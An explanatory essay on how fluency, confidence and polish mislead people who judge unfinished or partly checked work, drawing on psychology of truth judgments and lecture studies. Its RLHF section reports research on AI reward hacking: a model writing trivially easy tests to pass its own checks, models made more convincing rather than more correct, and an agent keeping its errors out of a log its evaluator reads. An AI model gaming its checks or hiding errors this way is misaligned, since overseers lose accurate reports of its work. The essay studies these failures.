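# Fluency, Confidence and Polish as Misleading Cues When Judging Partial Work

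## How people judge work whose quality they cannot yet see

People often have to judge a piece of work before they can know how good it is. An investor backs a company that has no customers yet. A supervisor approves a thesis chapter without rerunning the analysis. Someone who has asked a chatbot about a drug interaction has perhaps five minutes to decide whether to believe the answer. In these situations, people rely on how easily the work reads, how sure its author sounds, and how finished it looks. Psychologists have studied judgment from such outward signs since the first half of the twentieth century. It is now an engineering problem too, because developers train language models on people's ratings, and when raters mistake these signs for quality, training can reward the model for producing them.

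### Partial work and its surface

Partial work is work whose quality nobody can see yet, either because it is unfinished or because the judge can check only some of it. For example, a two-year plan to move a hospital's records to a new system may read well and still fail in month nine, and rereading the plan cannot show in advance whether it will. Each step of a draft proof is already right or wrong, but a reader who has checked four of its twenty steps does not know whether the other sixteen are right, and a gap in any of them can invalidate the proof.

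The last example is a program that someone has tried only on easy inputs. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. They rewarded the tests for being correct, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, such as tests that all had the same right answer. The code then scored well on the model's own tests but badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

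A cue is a visible feature that a judge uses to infer a quality they cannot see. Three cues matter most for partial work. Processing fluency is how easy something feels to take in. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, trace it to repetition, familiar structure, and features of the presentation such as contrast or rhyme. People feel the total ease but apparently cannot tell where it came from, so the ease of a clear argument can feel much like the ease of clear type. Expressed confidence is how certain an author or speaker sounds, which may differ from how often they are right. Polish is surface finish, such as clean prose, formatting, citations, smooth delivery, and attractive design.

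Fluency, confidence and polish often occur together, but work can have some without the others. A lawyer's memo can be polished, with immaculate footnotes, yet be hard to read and conclude only that the point is "arguable". A shouted slogan is fluent and confident but unpolished. All three differ from legibility, which is how easily a reader can check the work. A proof that numbers every step may be tedious to read but easy to check, while an elegant essay is hard to check if its smooth prose hides a missing premise.

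### The lens model

The standard way to describe such judgments is the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswik himself studied how people see the true size and distance of objects when the eye receives only a flat image. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the lens analogy came from his colleague Fritz Heider.

The model places a set of cues between the hidden quality and the judgment, like a lens through which the judge looks. A cue's validity is how well it tracks the hidden quality, and its use is how heavily the judge relies on it. Accuracy is the correlation between judgment and hidden quality over many cases. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the model with a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The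 median correlation between the estimates and the patients' actual IQ scores was 0.47. When someone reviews a draft, soundness corresponds to IQ and polish to the inkblot responses.

The model is useful because it separates how valid a cue is from how much people rely on it. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, noted that people may ignore a valid cue or rely on a cue more than its validity warrants, which he thought probable for many social stereotypes. He argued that a well-adjusted perceiver should give the most weight to the most valid cues. He had some early figures on validity from Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student who had measured photographs in a popular magazine. An object's height in the picture correlated at about 0.6 with its real distance from the camera, while the brightness of the spot correlated at only about 0.2.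 A viewer who relied mainly on brightness would judge distance badly, even though brightness is a real cue.

In its simplest form, an equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 gives a judge's accuracy as G × Rₑ × Rₛ, where Rₑ is how well the cues jointly predict the hidden quality, Rₛ is how consistently the judge uses them, and G is how closely the judge's weighting matches the best one. (The full version adds a term for whatever the judge picks up that a linear weighting of the cues leaves out.) If the visible features of a draft predict its soundness with a correlation of 0.5, even a judge with perfect weights and perfect consistency reaches only 0.5. To do better, the judge needs new information, which usually means checking the work.

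Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens-model results from 259 task environments and found that people's judgments were fairly accurate on average. But many applications of the model concern things like weather and disease, where nobody produces the cues to win approval the way authors do.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 drafts, of which 50 are sound, and has no time to check them, so the reviewer approves the polished ones. Careful authors tend to be careful about everything, so 40 of the sound drafts are polished and only 20 of the unsound ones. Authors then find out what the reviewer likes and learn to polish their drafts. In the next batch, 45 sound drafts and 45 unsound ones are polished.

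| | First batch | After authors learn to polish |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts with polish | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Unsound drafts with polish | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Drafts approved | 60 | 90 |
| Share of approved drafts that are sound | 67% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of polish | 2 | 1 |

Approvals rose by half, although no draft improved. The false positive rate, which is the share of *unsound* drafts that were approved, rose from 20 of 50 to 45 of 50. It is easy to confuse with the share of *approved* drafts that were unsound, which rose from a third to a half.

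Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a polished draft is sound. In the first batch it is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67,

and in the second it is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, the same as for a draft picked blindly. The likelihood ratio is a shorter route to the same place. It divides the chance of seeing polish on a sound draft by the chance of seeing it on an unsound one. At first that is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so polish turns even odds into odds of two to one. Later it is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and polish leaves the odds where they were.

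A reviewer could easily miss that correct decisions had fallen from 70 in 100 to 50, because the number of sound drafts approved rose from 40 to 45 and fewer good authors had cause to complain. To see the fall, someone would have to go back and count the unsound drafts.

The base rate of true statements matters as much as the strength of the cue. Reber and Unkelbach report a calculation by a reviewer of their paper, who supposed that one statement in a thousand is true, that a third of true statements feel fluent, and that only one false statement in a thousand does. A true statement is then over 300 times as likely to feel fluent as a false one, yet a fluent statement is still only about 25% likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach restrict their own analysis to statements a person has met before, and conclude that trusting fluency is justified as long as most of those are true.

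That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the main calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. This sets the likelihood ratio at 1, so the result depends entirely on the base rate of true statements, and fluency doesn't help distinguish them from false ones. Reber and Unkelbach do give reasons to expect a ratio above 1, since a fact has one true version and countless false ones, and the true version should therefore be repeated more often. They also note exceptions in marketing and political campaigns, where people repeat claims to make them feel familiar.

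### Three ways a cue misleads

Some cues have little relation to quality, and relying on them adds noise to a judgment. Brunswik reviewed research on judging people from their physical appearance and found that the validities were mostly very low. The correlation between height and IQ, about 0.10 or 0.15, was among the best-established results.

Other cues do track quality, but judges give them too much weight. Polish was one such cue in the first batch of drafts. Approving drafts on polish alone was even the right policy, provided that approving an unsound draft did less than twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That may well be true of a newsletter, but not of a bridge design. A reviewer who felt 95% sure that each polished draft was sound would have been treating a likelihood ratio of 2 as if it were 19.

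The remaining possibility is that a cue tracked quality until someone was rewarded for producing it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, clarifies that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions in force when someone collected the data, not spurious ones. The link between polish and soundness in the first batch was real, but it depended on nobody yet polishing for the reviewer's benefit.

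A study of past drafts would show which cues never indicated quality and how much weight to give the ones that did. But a cue that authors are only now learning to fake would still look reliable in those drafts.

The severity of the collapse varies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines how the average of the real goal G changes among cases where the measure M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises. In the best case, M stays informative and the average of G rises to its maximum. In the "strong" case, the average falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes much of the difference to the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are common enough compared with very high quality, most of the top scores belong to cases where the measure is badly wrong. Selecting for higher scores then becomes useless and, with still more extreme gaps, harmful.

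Polish was useless as a cue to quality in the reviewer's second batch, but the result could have been worse or better. If authors had spent time on formatting that they would otherwise have spent on checking, fewer than 50 drafts would have been sound. If formatting had made them reread their work and catch mistakes, polish might have remained a decent cue even though it was rewarded.

### Training a model on approval

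Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the reviewer's habits into a machine. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person compares them and picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).
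4. Developers then adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. They usually add a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model learns the right-hand side of the lens model, which covers the cues people use and how heavily they weigh them. It learns about the left-hand side, how well those cues track quality, only through the raters' judgment. If raters favour polish beyond its validity, an accurate reward model will too, and the policy will supply polish without anyone intending to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run long, a reward model may still learn to score length itself, and selecting on that score then yields longer answers that are no better.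 Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF had made models more convincing to evaluators short of time without making them more correct.

Misleading cues are a greater problem when raters see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a deliberately simple case in which an agent carries out tasks in a user's computer terminal and the human evaluator sees only a log file. Training can favour an agent that keeps its errors out of the log, so that the evaluator overestimates how well it did. If the evaluator is sceptical, training can instead favour an agent that fills the log with detail to avoid being underrated, even though the evaluator would rather not read that detail after a success. Scepticism alone therefore does not solve the problem, since it can lead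 the agent to show more detail without doing better work.

This matters most for training that approves a model's steps one at a time. In the method Farquhar and colleagues propose, the reward for a step depends on whether it seems useful to an overseer and deliberately excludes what happens afterwards. Every step is then partial work, and no later failure corrects a mistaken approval. The researchers acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. The risk of error also compounds over several steps. Suppose the reviewer from the worked example approved each step of a five-step plan on polish alone. At the first batch's rate, each approved step would be sound two times in three, so all five would be sound about 13% of the time if the steps were independent. Once everyone had learned to polish, the figure would be about 3%.

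## Statements that seem truer because they are easy to read or familiar

The smallest piece of partial work is a single claim that the reader can't check. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, and a reviewer has time to check only a few. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge claims they can't check. There is good evidence that people believe a statement more when they have seen or heard it before, and much weaker evidence that they believe it more when the type is easy to read.

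### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. The statements covered topics such as politics, sport and the arts, and were plausible but too obscure for most college students to know. People rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, and only some statements were repeated in every session. People became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the other statements did not change.

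Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, people see a set of statements and later judge the truth of a mix of old and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combines 366 effect sizes from 182 such studies, with 31,184 participants. It excludes experiments that showed a statement several times before the test, so its figures describe the effect of a single earlier exposure.

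Ye and colleagues measured the effect in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. Before any correction, the average was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.64). But the effects tended to be largest in the small, imprecise studies, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The researchers therefore estimated how effect size grew with imprecision and used this to calculate the effect in a perfectly precise study. That lowered the average to 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of an old statement is higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 66% for the uncorrected figure and 50% if there were no effect.

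The corrected figure is still rather uncertain. The correction works less well when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do, and many papers did not report the standard deviations needed for the calculation. Filling these gaps in different ways gave averages from 0.35 to 0.44. There was also reason to suspect selective publication, because Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) had found statistically significant results in 96% of the studies they surveyed in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Even so, the effect is very unlikely to be an artefact, because it remained after the correction and the 43 studies with a low risk of bias did not differ significantly from the others.

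The comparison between true and false statements matters most for judging partial work. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues allowed for other features of the studies. Repetition therefore makes people more willing to accept a claim without making them noticeably better at telling which claims are right.

Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) reanalyzed eight data sets, with 38,904 judgments by 1,105 people, in *The truth revisited*. The overwhelming majority of people believed repeated statements more, but a minority reliably believed them less. They found good evidence of this minority in five of the eight sets.

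### How ease turns into belief

The usual explanation has three steps. First, people process a statement faster the second time, even if they don't remember the first, and feel this as ease. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which a word slowly emerges from behind a visual mask. People identify the word sooner if they have seen it before, and such effects depend little on whether they consciously recall seeing it.

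Second, the effect of ease depends on what people attribute it to. If they attribute it to something irrelevant, such as having read the sentence ten minutes ago, they give it little weight in judging whether the sentence is true. Ease seems to have the most influence when it is surprising. In a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, people read real words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION, and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. They read the real words most easily, but most often falsely "remembered" non-words like HENSION. People expect real words to be easy to read, but when a made-up word is easy too, that seems to need an explanation, and familiarity is the obvious one.

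Third, people apply a rule that what comes easily is probably true. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), Hassan and Barber explain that people learn this rule over time because ease and truth tend to go together. An experiment that Unkelbach published in 2007 supports this explanation by showing that people can be taught the opposite rule. Participants first judged obviously true or obviously false statements and got feedback. The false statements always appeared in strong colours and the true ones in faint colours. When participants moved on to obscure statements, they judged the faint ones more likely to be true. They also applied the new rule to repetition, judging unfamiliar statements truer than familiar ones.

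Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, found that people can sometimes tell one source of ease from another, although the earlier transfer had suggested they cannot. Reversing the rule was harder when the training used repetition instead of colour. When the test statements varied in both colour and familiarity, people did not apply what they had learned about colour to familiarity.

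How people interpret ease also depends on the question they are asking. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true. A reviewer checking whether a familiar sentence is sound could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one checking whether it is spin.

A rival explanation, the referential theory, gives ease a smaller role. It holds that a statement seems true when the things it mentions connect coherently in the reader's memory, and that repetition strengthens those connections. Both explanations may be partly right. But if ease matters in itself, a statement readers have never seen should also seem truer when it is printed in clear type, and stronger connections in memory would not explain that.

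### Clear type and strong colours

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance.

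The effect was small. Silva and colleagues put it at 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 54% on the scale where repetition scores 60%. They also list later results, which vary widely:

- Parks and Toth (2006) found no significant overall effect of readability, only an interaction with another factor, with a size of 0.12.
- Hansen and colleagues (2008) found an effect of 0.51. In their experiment, the colours switched unexpectedly from hard to easy.
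- Unkelbach (2007) found effects between 1.09 and 1.65, but he had just taught his participants that colour predicted truth. Ordinary readers get no such lesson.

In the most recent test, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies modelled on the one by Hansen and colleagues. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect how easy the text was to read. But neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected which statements participants believed. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

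A reviewer of the 2026 meta-analysis wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that colour has a weaker effect than repetition, but that this does not show that visual ease matters less than other kinds of ease. Showing that would require adjusting the colours and the repetition until both felt equally easy. This is a fair point about the theory, but it makes less difference in practice, because most drafts sent for review probably differ less in readability than pale and strong lettering do.

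Other kinds of ease may have a larger effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed, rating "birds of a feather flock together" above a version ending in "conjointly". But in the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020), pictures that offered no evidence made no difference, and participants judged statements by whether the source was an expert.

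An author who wants readers to believe a doubtful claim would therefore do better to repeat it than to choose a clearer font.

### What weakens the effect

Repetition has less effect on how true a statement seems if people judge its truth when they first encounter it. In that case the later effect was only 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.47 when people had simply read or heard the statement, and 0.42 when they had done something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it was. Ye and colleagues suggest that asking whether a claim is true brings relevant knowledge to mind. The protection seems to wear off after about two days, though, so a claim that a reviewer questions on Monday may seem truer by Friday because it is familiar.

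Learning that a statement is false also helps, but how people learn it seems to matter. Ye and colleagues found that the effect reversed, to −0.90, when experimenters told people which statements were wrong at the end of the first phase or just before the test. When people had only a "false" label, the estimate was 0.27, too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fairly large one. These estimates come from seven and five effect sizes respectively, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

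Results are mixed when people know only that a source is unreliable. In a 1992 experiment, Begg and colleagues told participants that every statement in a male voice was true and every statement in a female voice was false, or the other way round. Participants later judged the "false" statements more likely to be true than new ones, apparently because they had forgotten which voice went with which statement. That result has not proved typical, as the 16 estimates that Ye and colleagues pooled for unreliable sources average −0.21, with an interval that only just includes zero.

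General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, and neither did extra time to judge them. The effect was 0.42 when people had five seconds or less to judge each statement and 0.37 when they could take as long as they liked. More time probably does little to help people who have nothing to check a statement against.

Repetition had a weaker effect on news headlines (0.17) than on plain statements (0.41), possibly because social media posts make readers wary. Other researchers have found that repetition does not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible claims, or in headlines phrased as questions, perhaps because a question doesn't assert anything.

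In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a statement raised people's belief in it even when it contradicted their own knowledge, which was checked for each participant at the end of the experiment. Researchers had previously assumed that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just from hearing it again. In a second experiment, Fazio and colleagues fitted statistical models to the judgments and concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge available.

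Later work has challenged that second conclusion. The question is whether people consult fluency or knowledge first. Researchers reanalysed the existing data and found that the two models fitted about equally well. They then ran two new experiments, with 324 people, under conditions better suited to telling the models apart, and the results favoured knowledge first. If that is right, experts are fairly safe when they can recall the relevant fact, and depend on fluency mainly when they can't. They often can't when judging partial work, since even an expert has no stored answer about whether a new design will work.

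### When trusting fluency is reasonable

In an experiment, the researcher decides which statements to repeat, so repetition is not evidence of truth, though it may be outside the laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach's defence of fluency depends on most familiar statements being true, and requires only that people be right more often than chance.

To see what this amounts to, they take a figure from an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in which 71 students judged 120 difficult statements and called about 60% of the repeated ones true. Suppose that 90 of every 100 familiar statements are true, and that a reader accepts 60% of them regardless of which they are. The reader correctly accepts 54 true statements and correctly rejects 4 false ones, which makes 58 correct judgments. In general, if t is the share of statements that are true and j is the share that the reader accepts,

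accuracy = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j).

With j at 60%, accuracy is above 50% whenever more than half of the statements are true. The first row below is Reber and Unkelbach's example, and the others apply the same formula to settings where fewer of the statements are true.

| Share of familiar statements that are true | Correct judgments | False statements accepted, per 100 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
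| 90% | 58% | 6 | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 60% |
| 20% | 44% | 48 | 60% |

The false positive rate is the same in every row because the calculation treats true and false statements as equally fluent. Someone who accepted 60 of every 100 statements at random would also get 58 right in the first row, and someone who accepted everything would get 90. Trusting the source may be enough for a person reading an encyclopedia, but a reviewer's job is to catch the false statements.

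It is also unclear how often the first row applies to partial work. As evidence that most statements are true, Reber and Unkelbach cite a comparison of Wikipedia with a professional cancer database, which found inaccuracies in under 2% of cases on both sites. But both are finished references that editors maintain and correct. A first draft hasn't been corrected in this way, so its share of true claims could be much lower.

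*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) offers a stronger defence of believing repeated statements more. It uses a formal model to show that doing so makes people more accurate when a source is generally credible but sometimes makes errors. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. After one report, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. If the source works out the answer again from scratch and reaches the same result, the odds rise to 81 to 1, because two independent errors are much rarer than one. If it just copies its first answer, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

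When a document repeats a figure, the author has usually just copied it. A business plan may give the size of its market in the summary, the introduction and the conclusion, although someone estimated it only once. By the third mention the figure will feel familiar, but the reader has no more reason to believe it than at the first.

### Making text harder to read

If easy reading makes people too trusting, making a text harder to read might make them think more carefully. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people did better on reasoning problems printed in a hard-to-read font. The idea was attractive partly because changing a font is easy.

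Other researchers could not reproduce the result. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (2014) mentions an unsuccessful attempt by Thompson and colleagues. In 2015 Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the hard-to-read font had no effect on how many problems people solved. The font slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason. Aktepe and Heck's participants also took longer over faint text but did not judge it differently.

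*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* also faults the early studies for measuring only the share of correct answers. That share can change because people get better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or because they become more reluctant to accept any argument. If an ugly font made a reviewer reject more drafts of every kind, the false positive rate would fall, but fewer sound drafts would get through.

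## Smooth lectures and what students learn from them

A student leaving a lecture can't easily tell how much of it will still be useful in the exam, let alone in next year's course. Students have to judge this anyway, because they must decide how much to revise and universities ask them to rate the lecturer. In experiments, lecturers with a smooth delivery consistently get much better ratings. Results are mixed on whether smooth delivery helps students learn, and any benefit seems to be small.

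### One script, two deliveries

In 2013 the psychologists Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney made two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same instructor explained a scientific concept using the same script. In one she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from her notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly.

According to the summary by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, students rated the fluent instructor 4.2 out of 5 on average and the hesitant one 1.5. Right after the video, they also predicted their scores on a memory test. Students who had watched the hesitant version predicted their actual scores roughly correctly, while those who had watched the fluent version predicted they would recall about twice as much as they did. The two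 groups' actual scores did not differ significantly.

The hesitant delivery did not necessarily make students better judges of their own memory. People usually overestimate how much they will remember, so anything that lowers their predictions tends to make those predictions more accurate.

The videos were also unlike most teaching. They lasted about a minute, which is too short for students to get bored, and contained only ten simple ideas. Students had little to look at except the instructor.

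### Longer lectures

Carpenter and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture prepared for a real class. It covered signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from background noise. Both versions had the same slides, animations and script. Students heard the instructor but did not see her, and in the hesitant version she often said "um" and sometimes trailed off. In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, Witherby and Carpenter later had students watch the same lecture on their own computers, wherever they liked.

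The table gives the average scores for the fluent version first. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how much higher students rated the fluent instructor's effectiveness.

| Experiment | Students | Predicted score | Actual score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, immediate test | 70 | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% | 1.26 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, test after 10 minutes | 102 | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% | 0.53 |
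| Carpenter and colleagues, test after a day | 91 | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% | 1.14 |
| Witherby and Carpenter, first experiment | 112 | 53% / 48% | 61% / 54% | 0.59 |
| Witherby and Carpenter, second experiment | 214 | 54% / 52% | 56% / 55% | 0.62 |

The fluent instructor got clearly better ratings every time, but learning differed significantly only on the test given a day later. Weighted by number of students, the five comparisons put the fluent version about 2 percentage points ahead, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 5, which is compatible with no benefit or a small one.

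Students' predictions did not differ significantly between the two versions in any of these experiments. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the longer lecture gave students other things to base their predictions on, so in the third experiment they asked students what they had used. Most said they had relied on the difficulty of the material and on their own ability to learn. Only 27% of those who heard the fluent version, and 45% of those who heard the hesitant one, said they had relied heavily on the instructor. Among these students, the overconfidence found in 2013 reappeared, but only for the fluent version. That result comes from only 12 people in the fluent group, though across the whole group, those who relied more on the instructor also tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.34).

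The effect of fluency also depended on how the question was worded. In three of the five experiments, students who heard the fluent version gave higher ratings when asked how well they had learned the material, but did not predict significantly higher scores. Asking for a score may make people think about the test, while a general question may let their impression of the speaker influence the answer more.

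In their second experiment, Witherby and Carpenter also showed half of the students washed-out slides. Students noticed, but the faint slides affected neither their test scores nor their ratings of the instructor. They seem to have blamed the instructor for her hesitation but not for the slides, much as readers discount ease they can trace to something irrelevant.

### When the fluent lecture taught more

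Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, tried to replicate the 2013 result, which Wilford had helped to produce. Students watched a video, predicted their score and wrote down everything they could remember. They then repeated the task with a second video so that the researchers could test whether practice improved their predictions. Across three experiments, students generally predicted higher scores for both videos when the lecturer was fluent, but they also remembered more, so their higher expectations were partly right.

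It isn't clear why the results differ. Length alone doesn't explain it, because the 22-minute lecture gave no consistent advantage. The type of test doesn't seem to explain it either. Writing down everything one remembers is harder than answering multiple-choice questions and might expose gaps that the easier test hides, but the 2013 experiment also measured recall and found no significant difference.

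The simplest explanation is that fluency helps a little and most of the experiments were too small to detect it reliably. With 50 students in each group, an experiment would detect a true benefit of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in six. So some experiments would find a benefit and others would not, even if nothing important differed between them.

All these experiments may also miss a benefit of fluent lectures that builds up over a term. Students had to sit through a single lecture, but in a real course they can stop coming. In Witherby and Carpenter's second experiment, students who heard the fluent version said they would be more likely to watch the lectures regularly if they took the course (3.25 against 2.59 out of 5).

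### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known study of smooth but empty teaching is much older and much weaker. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a Hollywood actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in medical education. He knew nothing about either subject and had prepared from a short magazine article. The researchers coached him to fill an hour with contradictions, irrelevant jokes and vague, unexplained references. His audience of medical educators rated him very highly, with over 90% finding the lecture interesting and well organised, and nobody reported suspecting a hoax. Two further audiences brought the total to 55 people, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the study.

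Naftulin and his colleagues concluded that satisfied students may have only an illusion of having learned. But as one of them later acknowledged, they had neither tested the audience nor asked whether people thought they had learned anything. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, used the same actor in an experiment. He recorded a lively and a flat version of three lectures on the biochemistry of memory, which covered 26, 14 and 4 teaching points. The researchers randomly assigned 207 students among the six recordings and gave them a rating form and a 26-question test.

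| | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, lively delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Test score, lively delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test score, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture much higher than the other two. When it was lively, cutting the lecture from 26 points to 4 lowered test scores but made no significant difference to the ratings. The lively delivery therefore raised the ratings and made them less informative about the lecture's content.

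The lively delivery also raised test scores, by more than two questions on average. Ware and Williams left open the possibility that some of this gain came from students trying harder on the test. Students who heard a lively lecture covering only 4 points scored as well as those who heard a flat one covering all 26, and they can hardly have learned the 22 missing points from the actor. Carpenter and colleagues list three later experiments with expressive lecturers that found no significant difference in test scores and others that found a clear benefit.

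In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original lecture footage to university students. To test several explanations for the high ratings, they dropped the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students against agreeing with everything, and tried the lecture on graduate students who had studied game theory (Kurtz, 2014, *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect'*). The ratings stayed high each time. But when asked, almost all the students said they hadn't learned anything.

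This undermines the claim that the audience had an illusion of learning, but it is weaker evidence that students can judge a lecture with real content. A student who tries to recall one thing the speaker taught in an hour of nonsense will find nothing, whereas after a real lecture the student can always recall something and has to estimate how much.

### Physics classes that felt worse and taught more

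*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two teaching methods, whereas the lecture videos differed only in style. The researchers randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to a passive or an active class with the same content and handouts. In the passive class, an experienced and highly rated instructor lectured and showed students how to solve each problem. In the active class, students first tried the problems in small groups and then got the solution. The instructors did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better.

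Students in the active class did better on the test but felt they had learned less. The lecture students agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class and learned a great deal, that the instructor was effective, and that they wished all their physics courses were taught this way. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* says that McCarty and Deslauriers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results, and gives the number of students as almost 150.

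Students took ease as a sign that they were learning, but in this comparison it went with learning less. Ease was more misleading here than in the typical lecture-video study, where it had little relation to learning. One reason may be that a good lecturer does the difficult reasoning for the students, who can follow each step without discovering which ones they could not have taken themselves.

Like the Dr Fox studies, the survey mixes learning with enjoyment. Someone could want more lectures without believing that they teach more. But the gap also appears when students are asked only about learning. In the survey data analysed in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. That survey compared existing classes,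 so other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

In the randomised trial described in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, by contrast, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions and favoured active teaching on all four survey questions. The researchers suggest that students who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. Differences in subject matter or greater familiarity with the format could also explain the result.

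### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

All these experiments measured learning soon after the lecture. But an introductory course is meant to prepare students for later courses, and a test at the end of it may be a poor measure of how well it has prepared them. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students into those later courses.

This is usually hard to do, because students choose their professors and drop subjects they dislike. If ambitious students pick demanding professors, those professors' students will do well later whatever happens in class. The US Air Force Academy removes most of these problems:

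- The registrar assigns students at random to sections of each required course, averaging about 20 students, so they cannot choose their professor.
- Everyone teaching a course follows the same syllabus and gives the same exam.
- Mathematics professors share the marking. One marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on, so a lenient professor can't lift the scores of his or her own class.
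- Students must take nine later courses that require introductory calculus, such as aeronautics and electrical engineering, even if they major in the humanities.

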